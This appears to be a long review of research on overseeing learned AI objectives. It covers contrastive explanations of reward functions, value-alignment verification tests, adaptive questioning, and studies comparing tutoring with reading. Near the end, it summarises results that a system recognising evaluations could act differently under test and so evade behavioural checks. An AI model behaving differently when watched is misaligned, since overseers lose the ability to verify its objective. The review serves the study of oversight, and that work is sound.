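Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. The agent had learned its reward from 1,000 demonstrations. They used a second neural network in place of human readers. They trained it on 800 explanations, giving it 46 measurements of each stretch, such as the time spent using an item, and then tested how well it predicted the rewards in explanations it had not seen. Its predictions were most accurate after training on pairs from the tree search and least accurate after training on randomly generated pairs, but the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60.

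The explanations therefore carry some information about the reward, but not all of it. The experiment covered only one learned reward in one environment, and a network that learns from 800 examples is a poor substitute for a person who might look at ten. The experiment also measured how well a learner could predict the reward function, which is easier than noticing where that function differs from what people want.

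The validity criterion also makes errors like the coffee robot's hard to find. If two paths differ only in how close they come to the laptop, the robot gives them the same score, so their validity is zero. A search for large differences in reward will therefore miss the comparison that would reveal the missing weight. The most informative set of weights in the experiment gave a validity of 0.982 out of a possible 1.

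*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to the reward models that score chatbot replies. Given two replies, a language model makes the preferred one worse, or the other one better, in one of 15 respects such as helpfulness, harmlessness or length. The method then tests whether that change reverses the reward model's preference. In one example, the prompt asked for advice about school exams. Making the preferred reply vague lowered its score but left it in first place, whereas making it encourage cheating put the other reply ahead. The method needs only the reward model's scores, but it can test only the 15 respects on its list.

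He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to propose reasons in its own words instead of using the list. They then checked whether adding the behaviour named in each reason to the lower-scoring reply raised that reply's score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring reply lowered that one's. For one reward model, 21% of the reasons from Jiang and colleagues' method passed both checks, compared with 36% of those from GPT-4o and 48% of those from the best trained explainer. Clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures. Still, the reasons from that explainer could be used to predict correctly which reply the reward model preferred 92% of the time, so a reason can evidently help someone predict a choice without having caused it.

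These checks are most useful when a reward model favours something it should not. From 50 pairs of replies, He and colleagues identified six habits that one reward model seemed to favour, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's own details. They then trained it further on examples in which the worse reply had these habits. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary data, so knowing the habits accounted for 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained.

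### Rewards that take the form of a tree

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn a reward function that is readable from the start. It is a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the distance to the goal is at least 1.16. The answers lead to a leaf, which gives the reward for one time step in that kind of situation.

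The algorithm learns the tree from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. It first estimates a score for each whole run and spreads that score evenly over the run's time steps, because the comparisons don't show which steps earned the person's approval. It then repeatedly adds the question that best separates high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, and finally prunes the tree to balance accuracy against size. A run's total score is the number of steps it spends in each leaf times that leaf's reward, added up over all leaves, so the earlier subtraction also works here, with leaves in place of features.

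One of their trees came from 62 people's judgements of a simulated car that had to drive to a goal. The trained car sometimes reached the goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The top of the tree looked sensible, with a reward of 0.613 per step for being very close to the goal. Further down, the tree penalised leaving a narrow horizontal band and gave 0.254 per step for certain positions in which the car was far from the goal and facing away from it. Bewley and Lecue traced this to the training runs. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most easily when the goal was also to the right. Most successful runs therefore went straight along the band, and the algorithm rewarded features that usually accompanied success, such as staying in the band.

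Two runs from late in training show how a contrastive answer would expose this. In one, the car spent 104 of its 200 steps very close to the goal. In the other, it spent all 200 steps far away and facing the wrong way. Multiplying steps by rewards gives about 63 points for the good run and 51 for the bad one, and the learned reward ranked both in the top tenth of all runs. An overseer who asked what raised the bad run's score would learn that the car earned points for facing away from the goal.

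Plots of other trees revealed rewards that were roughly right but too broad. In a simulated moon landing, one tree gave a high reward for being near the ground at any speed, and the craft crashed. When the person spread the same number of judgements over more of the training, the new tree rewarded a slow descent and the landings became softer.

These are the clearest cases so far of people finding a wrong objective by reading a reward function. But Bewley and Lecue were reading trees of their own design, and in the car's case they already knew that something was wrong. They did not test whether an overseer who had seen only good runs would spot the fault. The car's tree also contained a visible mistake, a reward for facing the wrong way. A tree for the coffee robot would contain no question about laptops, and a reader would have to notice that one was missing.

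### Shorter answers and higher trust

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses among ready-made plans according to its beliefs and goals. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how including a foil (the "that" in "why this rather than that?") shortens such an agent's answers. This evidence comes from a different setting than learned rewards, because people write these agents' goals and nobody has to infer them.

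In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. Asking only "why?" produces six reasons: it wants kitchen coffee, it has its own card, a staff card is available, Ann (who has a coffee machine) is not in her office, it prefers its own card to a colleague's, and it prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. Asking why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's leaves only two: it has its own card, and it prefers to use it. The method drops every goal the two actions share and any decision the agent made before they diverge. If the asker names no alternative, the method works out all the valid ones and keeps any reason relevant to at least one.

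Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten reasons, the typical contrastive explanation stopped getting longer. But leaving out reasons that don't bear on the contrast can also hide a fault. If the agent should have gone to the shop, asking whose card it used won't reveal that mistake.

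Shorter answers are not always easier to use either. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) asked people to predict an agent's next move in a maze. Participants saw either a complete diagram of the agent's behaviour or a contrastive one, which showed only where the behaviour differed from a simple rule they had memorised. When the complete diagram was the same size or smaller, people generally worked faster with it or found the task easier. Even when the contrastive diagram was much smaller, it gave no significant advantage. Participants had to recall the rule before they could use the contrastive diagram, and that effort may have cancelled the benefit of its smaller size.

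Winikoff also tested the explanations on people and analysed responses from 104 participants. They read about three situations involving a robot making pancakes and three involving a drone helping with search and rescue. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. For example, when the robot mixed the batter by hand, the contrastive explanation was only that it had no mixer, while the full one added that it wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes.

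For both systems, median trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation about equally for quality and level of detail, and those who saw contrastive ones felt they understood the system better in only one of the six situations. When participants compared the two directly, they favoured the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others. Seeing an explanation did not significantly raise trust compared with seeing none. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation.

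Winikoff suspects that some of the foils did not match what participants were wondering about. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the foil was tossing the pancake in the air, so the contrastive explanation was that the robot had a spatula. Someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was done, but the explanation left that out because of the foil. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

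Higher trust doesn't show that people got better at detecting errors. The systems behaved sensibly in all six situations, so participants were right to trust them and had no errors to find. If contrastive explanations only make people more comfortable, they would also raise trust in a faulty system, leaving its overseer worse off. A study by Omeiza and colleagues, which Winikoff cites, comes closer to testing whether people can detect faults. People who received contrastive explanations of a self-driving car understood it no better than those who received plain "why" explanations, but they were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. However, they already knew that something had gone wrong, which an overseer often doesn't know.

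### Who chooses the foil, and can the overseer ask again?

Some methods choose the foil for the user. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) uses the agent's second-best action, assuming this is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. That assumption is risky for an overseer looking for a wrong objective, because the agent ranks its options by that same objective. Suppose the coffee robot could also take a path that passes as close to the laptop as A but is one unit longer. The robot would rank this path second, ahead of the detour, and comparing A with it would not reveal the problem.

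At the other extreme, *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) allows the foil to be any alternative policy, meaning a whole way of behaving. An overseer could use such a method to ask why the robot generally takes short paths rather than avoiding electronics. In the accompanying study, 82 people said which explanations helped them most to understand an agent, but they were not asked to find a fault.

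The main methods differ in how much control they give the overseer:

| Method | Does it take a foil from the overseer? | Can the overseer follow up? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward differences (Juozapaitis and colleagues) | Yes, any pair of actions | Yes, by selecting another pair |
| Counterfactual trajectories (Wehner and colleagues) | No, the algorithm picks it | No |
| Rewritten replies (Jiang and colleagues; He and colleagues) | In part: the overseer can supply two replies, but a language model writes the variants | Only by submitting new replies |
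| Reward trees (Bewley and Lecue) | Yes, the overseer can compare any two runs | Yes, by consulting the tree again |
| Beliefs and desires (Winikoff) | Yes, if the overseer names one | Only with a separate question; Winikoff leaves dialogue to future work |

Even where the overseer can follow up, these methods treat each question separately and don't use earlier ones to work out what the overseer has misunderstood. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), the thesis behind the trajectory method, proposes a repeated exchange in which the person corrects the system. After seeing an explanation, the person gives new demonstrations or feedback, the system learns a new reward, and the algorithm explains that one. The coffee robot's owner could use this to demonstrate a better path after seeing the robot pass a laptop, but could not ask about laptops if the algorithm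 never chose an example with one.

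## Which questions expose a wrong objective, and must they be asked in sequence?

When the coffee robot explains why it took one path rather than another, its answer reveals the missing laptop weight only if the two paths differ in how close they come to the laptop. Computer scientists have worked out how an overseer can choose good comparisons and how many questions it takes. They have also shown when the overseer can write every question in advance, so that a printed test works as well as a conversation. That depends largely on whether the overseer already knows the right objective.

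### A driving test for robots

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design something like a driving test. Someone writes a short list of questions once, any robot can take the test, and only robots with acceptable objectives should pass. A robot counts as aligned if it does well enough by the person's standards, even if its weights differ from the person's:

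V*(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε, for every situation s

V*(s) is the highest expected total reward that any way of acting can earn from situation s, according to the person's reward function. V_robot(s) is the expected total reward for the robot's way of acting, by the same measure. The tolerance ε is how far V_robot(s) may fall below V*(s), and exact alignment means ε is zero. The definition applies to one environment at a time, so the coffee robot is exactly aligned in a room without laptops, even though its weight for laptops is wrong.

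In the simplest case, the person can write down their own weights, and the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same features. The robot is also rational, which means that it always takes an action that scores highest under its own reward function. The number of questions then depends on what the robot can answer:

| What the tester can ask for | Questions needed | Can a pass guarantee exact alignment? |
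|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | One | Yes |
| The reward for a single situation | At most one per feature | Yes |
| The total reward the robot expects from a situation or action | For each feature, at most one more than the number of situations an action can lead to | Yes |
| Which of two paths the robot prefers | Varies (two in one small grid world) | Yes |
| What the robot would do in a situation | No finite number is enough | No |

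In the last row, the tester can't assume that the robot is rational. If the robot picks between two actions at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten questions correctly. Asking more questions reduces this chance but never to zero.

### How each preference rules out weights

Asking which of two paths the robot prefers is close to asking a contrastive question, and the arithmetic is the same subtraction that produces a contrastive answer. If the person prefers the detour, path B, to the direct path A, the robot agrees only if

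w · [Φ(B) − Φ(A)] > 0

Here w is the robot's list of weights, Φ(A) is the list of path A's feature values, and the dot means multiplying each weight by the matching difference and adding the results. With a length weight of −1, the laptop weight must again be below −1.5 to meet the condition. The coffee robot's laptop weight is zero, so it fails.

Every possible set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The condition divides that space with a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side. The remaining side is called a half-space, and each further preference cuts away more of it. Brown and colleagues compare the person's best action with every worse one in every situation, which leaves a region with flat sides. They prove that a rational robot is exactly aligned if its weights lie inside that region.

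This would make for a very long test, but most of the questions are redundant. If the robot would go 2.5 metres out of its way to avoid one unit of nearness, its laptop weight must be below −2.5, so there is no need to check that it is below −1.5. A computer can shorten the test by going through the questions one at a time and removing any whose answer the remaining questions already settle.

The strict inequality (">") in the condition matters because a test that accepted indifference would pass a robot whose weights are all zero. Such a robot is indifferent between all paths, so it could behave perfectly or terribly.

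The guarantee holds in only one direction, because a robot that would behave well can still fail the test. For example, it might choose wrongly between two bad paths that it would never take, and the mistake would not affect its behaviour. When Brown and colleagues added randomly generated questions, such comparisons made the test so strict that almost no reward function passed.

### What the tests achieved in simulation

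In one grid world, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. The person's reward function gives 50 points for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for each water square. Two comparisons are enough to verify any rational robot there. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the other that it would rather walk on land than through water.

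Brown and colleagues also tried their tests on 50 misaligned robots in grid worlds of varying size. The tests that asked for weights or preferences caught all of them, but some robots passed tests that asked only for actions. One of these action tests, which asked about every situation where the choice of action mattered greatly, also got longer as the grid world grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated.

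People often can't write down their weights, so in a driving simulation, an algorithm instead asked a simulated person to choose between pairs of car journeys. It then removed duplicates, comparisons that were too close to matter and redundant questions, and gave the rest to the robots as a test. The best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 original questions. A classification counted as correct if it agreed with a much longer list of comparisons generated in the same way, so the result shows that a short test can replace a long one, but not that the long one covers everything the person cares about.

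A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy at best. About half of the reward functions were meant to be aligned, so guessing would have scored around 50%. The researchers supplied the preferences themselves, and they counted a reward function as aligned if the best journey under it seemed reasonable. They call this "unjustified" because it ignores situations that a sensible driver rarely reaches, where an error like the coffee robot's would go unnoticed.

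In this method, the questions that depend on earlier answers go to the person whose preferences the algorithm is trying to learn, while the robot gets a fixed test.

### Checking a known target and finding an unknown one

Brown and colleagues' test is an example of verification, which checks whether a learned objective matches a known target. Identification, which means finding out what the learned objective is, can take many more questions.

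Suppose the robot's length weight is −1 per metre, and its penalty for one unit of nearness to the laptop is a whole number from 0 to 15. The overseer can ask whether the robot would travel an extra 0.5 metres to avoid one unit of nearness, or an extra 1.5 metres, and so on up to 14.5 metres. A robot with a penalty of 3 would travel an extra 2.5 metres but not 3.5.

An overseer who has no idea what the penalty is can start in the middle, by asking whether the robot would go 7.5 metres. If it would not, the penalty is 7 or less, and the next question is about 3.5 metres. Each answer halves the possibilities, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and 1, so four questions are enough. If the overseer has to fix the questions in advance, all 15 are necessary, because only the question about 2.5 metres separates a penalty of 2 from 3, only the one about 3.5 metres separates 3 from 4, and so on.

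If the overseer knows that the penalty should be 3 and only wants to check that the robot learned it, two fixed questions are enough. The robot should say yes to 2.5 metres and no to 3.5. The coffee robot, whose penalty is 0, fails the first question.

| Task | Each question depends on earlier answers | All questions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Find the penalty | 4 | 15 |
| Check that it is exactly 3 | 2 | 2 |

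The gap widens as the required precision increases. In *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) consider a learner who must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. This takes about 1,000 randomly chosen examples, or about 10 if the learner uses each answer to choose the next example. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples at any precision, one just below it and one just above. Brown and colleagues turn teaching into testing by withholding the answers and asking the robot for them. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same kind of example, describes the reduction in the number of questions from asking adaptively as exponential, and assumes that every answer is correct.

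Brown and colleagues prove a similar result for whole reward functions. Suppose the person rates a situation at 0.60, on a scale from 0 for the worst situation to 1 for the best, and an error of 0.05 is acceptable. The tester builds two environments in which the robot can either stay in that situation or gamble between the best and worst ones. The robot should stay in the first environment, where the chance of the best outcome is 0.55, and gamble in the second, where the chance is 0.65. A robot that does both must rate the situation between 0.55 and 0.65.

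The same two environments can test every situation at once, however many there are. The number of environments needed to identify an unknown reward function this way grows with the logarithm of the number of situations and of the precision required. However, the robot has to supply its complete plan of action for each environment, so with 1,000 situations, the two "questions" require about 2,000 separate answers. The tester must also be able to construct these unusual environments.

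Verification can also take many questions. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, describe a case in which confirming the target takes nearly as many examples as there are possible targets. For example, suppose a correct robot avoids all 100 kinds of fragile object, each faulty robot ignores exactly one kind, and each question concerns a single object. Confirming that a robot is correct takes 100 questions, because each good answer rules out only one fault. Asking in sequence doesn't help, since "yes, I would avoid the vase" gives no hint about what to ask next. But an overseer who already suspects that a robot ignores laptops can expose that fault with one question.

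Between the two extremes, the overseer can't state the exact target but can describe the kind of rule it should be. *Active Property Testing* (2011) considers rules that output yes on up to d separate stretches of a line and no everywhere else. Learning such a rule takes a number of answers proportional to d, but the number needed to test whether a rule is of this kind, or close to it, does not grow with d.

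### When is it worth asking in sequence?

In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues use the term "adaptive querying" for choosing each question based on earlier answers. This is most useful when the overseer doesn't know where the error is and wants to find out what it is.

Suppose the robot has ten features like nearness to the laptop, each with a penalty from 0 to 15, and exactly one penalty is wrong. An overseer who knows all ten targets can check them with 20 fixed questions, two per feature. One answer will be wrong, which is reason enough to keep the robot out of the house. To find the value of the wrong penalty with questions fixed in advance, the overseer would need all 150. An overseer who can follow up needs at most 24, the first 20 to identify the faulty feature and up to four more to find its penalty. In this example,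 asking questions in sequence helps only to diagnose the error, since a fixed test is enough to detect it.

An overseer who doesn't know the targets has a harder job, because they have nothing to check the answers against. They may still recognise a bad answer. If the robot would not go even half a metre out of its way to avoid a laptop, its owner can see that something is wrong without knowing the right penalty. That question could also be on a fixed list.

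The advantage of asking in sequence also depends on what kinds of question are possible. If the robot can report its penalty, one question is enough. If it can answer yes or no about each of the four binary digits of its penalty, four fixed questions identify any penalty from 0 to 15, and the adaptive search also needs four. The 15 fixed questions were necessary only because every question had to be about a distance. A "why this rather than that?" question about two paths usually has the same restriction.

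*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) tests the value of asking questions in sequence in a related setting, where software asks people to compare options to find the best one. In simulations, choosing each comparison based on the current ranking helped most when there were many options and few questions. An overseer with ten minutes to check a complicated system is in a similar position, although the software was looking for a good option rather than a fault.

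### Choosing the most informative question

Halving works neatly when all 16 penalties are equally likely and every answer is reliable. A more general method is to choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty on average:

Gain(Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer to Q)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E means the average over the possible answers. Sixteen equally likely penalties have an entropy of 4 bits. Either answer to the question about 7.5 metres leaves eight penalties, or 3 bits, so that question gains 1 bit. The question about 0.5 metres gains only about 0.34 bits, because the answer will probably be yes, which rules out just one penalty.

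The best question changes if the overseer suspects a particular fault. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the robot ignores laptops completely, with the other penalties equally likely. The question about 0.5 metres now yields one bit of information, and the one about 7.5 metres yields about 0.84.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to robots that ask people about their preferences. A person may be unable to answer the question that would teach a robot most if answered perfectly. In the paper's example, a household robot has to learn how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under an earlier method, volume removal, the robot picks the question that would eliminate the most possibilities, so it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can tell the two speeds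 apart. Volume removal also gives its highest possible score to a question with two identical options.

Information gain avoids this if the robot has a realistic model of human error. The formula can be rewritten as

Gain(Q) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's preferences, averaged over the preferences they might have. If the options are identical, the person chooses at random, so both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If the robot can't predict the answer but the person would be sure of it, the gain is close to 1 bit.

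The laptop questions show the same effect. Suppose a person's true penalty is 8. If they are asked whether avoiding one unit of nearness is worth 7.5 metres, the two options' scores differ by only 0.5, and the Bradley–Terry formula predicts a correct answer about 62% of the time. If they are asked whether avoiding four units is worth 30 metres, the scores differ by 2, and the predicted rate rises to about 88%. Both questions test whether the penalty is above 7.5, but the second is easier to answer correctly because the scores are further apart.

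Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods with 15 people in simulations of driving and of tossing objects, and with 12 people and a real robot arm. Participants answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The researchers add that the robot should stop asking when even the best remaining question isn't worth the person's time and effort.

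When an overseer questions a robot, the hard part is judging the answers. The robot can say exactly whether it prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but the overseer does not know which answer is right. The most useful questions are therefore those on which the overseer has a firm opinion and a faulty robot would disagree.

### What these questions cannot settle

Different objectives can lead to the same choices. Doubling every weight, for example, leaves the ranking of paths unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of various kinds. This ambiguity is often harmless because all the candidates recommend the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)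 likewise notes that a reward function with the same best policies as the true one is enough for a system meant only to act well.

Ellis and colleagues point out that choosing questions by ordinary information gain leads to questions about weights that rarely or never affect a decision. Their method selects questions that would settle how the robot should behave. In tests with simulated human answers, it did up to 85% better than the standard method at learning rewards that carried over to new settings.

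The ambiguity becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose crossing a rough floor spills the coffee half the time. One reward function gives −10 for a spill and 0 for a dry crossing. Another gives −2 for a spill and −8 for a dry crossing, so it favours spilling. Both average −5 on that floor, so they lead to the same behaviour there. On a smoother floor, where the coffee spills 10% of the time, the averages are −1 and −7.4, and robots with these reward functions may choose different routes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from behaviour in one environment can be almost completely unconstrained wherever another environment's outcome probabilities differ.

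Here, asking has a clear advantage over watching. The question "Would you rather spill the coffee or arrive with it dry?" distinguishes the two robots immediately, and Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between particular courses of events don't have this ambiguity. But if the robot reports only which outcome it prefers, the overseer still won't know how strong that preference is, and therefore how much risk of a spill the robot would accept to save time. Questions about gambles, like those in Brown and colleagues' two environments, can reveal the strength of the preference.

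A feature that nobody has listed is a harder problem. If laptops are missing from the robot's list, a comparison that includes a laptop will expose the error, because the robot will choose as if the laptop feature had zero weight. But an algorithm working from the overseer's list won't deliberately produce such a comparison if laptops are missing from that list too, whether it fixes the questions in advance or adapts them. Brown and colleagues note that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person does and ask about the missing one. This only works if the person does something the robot can't explain, and the missing laptop feature won't lead to that in a room without laptops.

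The guarantees also assume that the robot answers according to the same reward function it acts on. A system that recognises a test could break this assumption. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that if systems can behave differently under evaluation, a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow a system's objective down to a group of objectives that look alike under those tests. A general procedure that certifies any system in all conditions is also unlikely to exist. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews proofs that this kind of checking is computationally intractable for some neural networks and impossible for sufficiently general programs, but adds that particular properties of restricted systems may still be easy to check.

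All the question counts above depend on the assumption that the possible objectives are known in advance and that each question is used to choose between them. An open-ended answer may also give the overseer a new idea to follow up. The counts leave out this possibility, and the mathematics of information gain does not measure how often it happens.

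## When does dialogue teach better than reading?

The formulas for choosing questions assume an overseer who draws the right conclusion from every answer. Real people misunderstand answers, lose concentration and forget what they meant to ask, and a conversation might help them in ways a text could not. Education researchers have studied this for decades by comparing students who talk with a tutor to students who read. Students have usually learned more from dialogue than from texts that were too hard or covered different material. When the text had the same content and suited its readers, they have often learned about as much from reading.

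### Seven experiments with matched content

Many early comparisons favoured tutoring because tutors could cover things the text left out. VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues (2007) tried to remove this advantage in *When Are Tutorial Dialogues More Effective Than Reading?*, which reports seven experiments testing whether one-to-one dialogue in ordinary language teaches more than a less interactive lesson with the same content.

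Students answered physics questions in short essays. One question was about a head-on collision between a light car and a massive truck. The vehicles exert equal forces on each other, but the car's motion changes more because the car has less mass. Many students believe that the heavier vehicle exerts more force. For each question, the researchers listed the points a good answer should make and the misconceptions students were likely to have, averaging nearly five of each. After writing an essay, a student either discussed it with a tutor or read a text, and then saw a model answer. The tutor was either a physics teacher or one of two computer programs, Why2-Atlas and Why2-AutoTutor.

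The researchers rewrote Why2-Atlas's dialogues as a text to serve as a content-matched control. For example, where the program asked which way gravity pulled on a pumpkin, the text stated that it pulled downwards. The text covered every error on the list, whereas the tutors discussed only those they noticed in a student's essay.

The table gives multiple-choice scores after training, adjusted for what students knew beforehand. The tests differed, so only scores within a row are comparable.

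| Experiment | Students | Material | Scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Had studied college physics | At their level | Human tutor 77%, Why2-Atlas 78%, Why2-AutoTutor 76%, matched text 79% | Tie |
| 2 | Had studied college physics | At their level | Why2-AutoTutor 73%, textbook 61%, no instruction 61% | Dialogue won |
| 3 | Had studied college physics | At their level, half as many problems | Why2-AutoTutor 72%, matched text 66% | No reliable difference |
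| 4 | Beginners | Too advanced | Human tutor 74% (spoken) or 66% (typed), matched text 57% | Dialogue won |
| 5 | Beginners | Too advanced, half as many problems | Human tutor 66%, Why2-Atlas 67%, Why2-AutoTutor 63%, matched text 60% | Tie overall |
| 6 and 7 | Beginners | At their level | Why2-Atlas 50%, Why2-AutoTutor 47%, matched text 49%, same text without essays 53% | Tie |

In Experiment 1, readers finished in about an hour. Students with a human tutor worked for two hours, not counting time spent waiting for typed replies, and those with a computer tutor worked for about three. But the experiment had only 86 students in four groups, so it could reliably detect only a large advantage of at least about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average student above about 84% of the comparison group. A smaller advantage may exist, since students with Why2-AutoTutor in Experiment 3 scored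 slightly better than readers on 14 of 17 measures, although none of the differences was statistically reliable.

Dialogue taught much better than reading in Experiment 2, but the reading condition was weaker. The readers studied passages from an ordinary physics textbook, wrote no essays, and did no better than students who had no instruction. The textbook was also less coherent than the matched text, and more of it was about introducing principles than applying them to problems like those on the test. Any of these differences could explain the result.

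Experiment 4 provides the best evidence for dialogue. Beginners worked with material written for students who had already taken college physics, and those who spoke with a human tutor outscored readers by 1.64 standard deviations. In Experiment 5, which used a shorter version of the material, only the beginners with the lowest starting scores benefited from a human tutor. They scored 62%, compared with 46% for similar readers, but these groups had just 9 and 11 students. When the researchers rewrote the material for beginners, the advantage of tutoring disappeared.

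VanLehn and colleagues explain this pattern with the zone of proximal development, a term from developmental psychology for the range of material that learners can manage with help but not alone. On this account, a tutor is valuable inside that range and adds little when learners can already follow the material by themselves.

The researchers also offer an explanation that gives dialogue less credit. The advanced text assumed that readers could analyse horizontal and vertical motion separately, and a human tutor could explain this to a beginner who had never done it. Dialogue therefore had its largest advantage where the researchers had the least control over content. A tutor's ability to fill such gaps is a real benefit of conversation, but a better text could also have filled this one.

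### The two-standard-deviation belief

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutoring could raise students' performance by two standard deviations, enough to put an average student above about 98% of a conventional class. Many people came to treat this as the normal benefit of a human tutor. But Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, point out that tutors can keep working on a topic until the student has mastered it, and that the advantage falls to about one standard deviation when this difference from the classroom is removed. Graesser and Person (1994), in *Question Asking During Tutoring*, cite a 1982 review of 52 studies that found an average advantage of only 0.4 standard deviations.

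Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, tested the related belief that more frequent interaction makes tutoring more effective, as VanLehn (2012) describes it in slides about the review. The review sorts computer tutors by how often they respond. An answer-based tutor lets students solve a problem on paper and responds only to the final answer. A step-based tutor responds to each step, such as an equation, and a substep-based tutor also asks about the reasoning behind a step.

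VanLehn found that more interaction improved results only up to a point, whereas the belief predicts that each increase would help and that human tutors would do best. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports that, compared with no tutoring, answer-based tutors improved results by 0.31 standard deviations, step-based tutors by 0.76 and human tutors by 0.79. Substep-based tutors did about as well as step-based and human ones. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* is named after this levelling-off.

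The review found that human tutors helped less than half as much as expected, and barely more than good software. It does not show how dialogue compares with reading, because it compared tutoring with no tutoring. LearnLab treats the matched text from the 2007 experiments as a simple kind of step-based tutor, presumably because students wrote an answer, read about likely errors and then revised. For an overseer, the nearest equivalent would be a workbook in which they write down a judgement before reading an explanation.

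### Why might a dialogue work?

Dialogue may help learners because it makes them put ideas into their own words. Chi and colleagues tested this idea with eighth-graders who were learning about the heart from a text with a tutor's help. In one study, the tutors taught as they liked and did most of the talking. In another, the researchers told tutors not to explain anything or say whether an answer was right, and to use only general prompts such as "What were you thinking there?" The students then did most of the talking and learned just as much. However, they also read more of the text themselves, so they still had a source of correct information.

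Writing or speaking may not be essential either. In Experiment 6, students who read the matched text without writing essays did as well as everyone else. They may have explained it to themselves silently, or the text may have been clear enough. VanLehn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Craig and colleagues had a computer tutor deliver all its material as a lecture. Listeners learned as much as students who conversed with the tutor, and when the researchers inserted probing questions into the lecture, listeners learned more than the tutored students. The questions may have added content, but a fixed explanation can evidently include some of what makes a dialogue effective.

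Feedback is another candidate. VanLehn's review supports it, since results improved sharply when tutors responded to each step instead of only to the final answer. Chi and colleagues describe related work in which students using a computer tutor for the programming language Lisp scored higher when it pointed out their errors. Compared with delayed feedback, immediate feedback halved the time they needed to reach a set standard but did not necessarily raise their final scores. The students learning about the heart managed without feedback, so it may matter most for skills like programming, where one early mistake can waste a lot of work.

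Chi and colleagues reviewed close studies of real tutors and found surprisingly little evidence that tutors adapt to the learner, which is how most people would explain why tutoring works. Two experienced physics tutors responded inconsistently to the same kind of mistake and used as many as eight different tactics to teach a single rule. In another analysis, a student showed signs of confusion six times during one problem, and the tutor ignored five of them. The student had seven misconceptions and overcame only two. These studies are small, but they suggest that tutors often follow their own plan instead of the student's needs.

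### Learning from someone else's conversation

If adaptation were essential, students should learn much less from watching a tutor help somebody else. Chi and Roy (2006), in *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, recorded an experienced physics instructor tutoring ten students individually. Ten pairs of other students then watched the recordings while trying to solve the same problems together. The researchers compared scores on measures of deep knowledge, adjusted for what students knew at the start:

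| How students learned | Score |
|---|---|
| With the tutor | 62.1% |
| Watching the tutoring in pairs | 59.5% |
| Working in pairs with a text | 50.9% |
| Watching the tutoring alone | 43.5% |
| Studying a text alone | 41.1% |

The pairs who watched did not differ significantly from the tutored students, and both groups did significantly better than the rest. Watching alone helped only some people. Those who often paused the recording or wrote on the board averaged 54.2%, compared with 37.7% for more passive viewers. *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively* (2008), a longer account of this work, also reports that students learned to solve physics problems just as effectively from watching in pairs as from being tutored.

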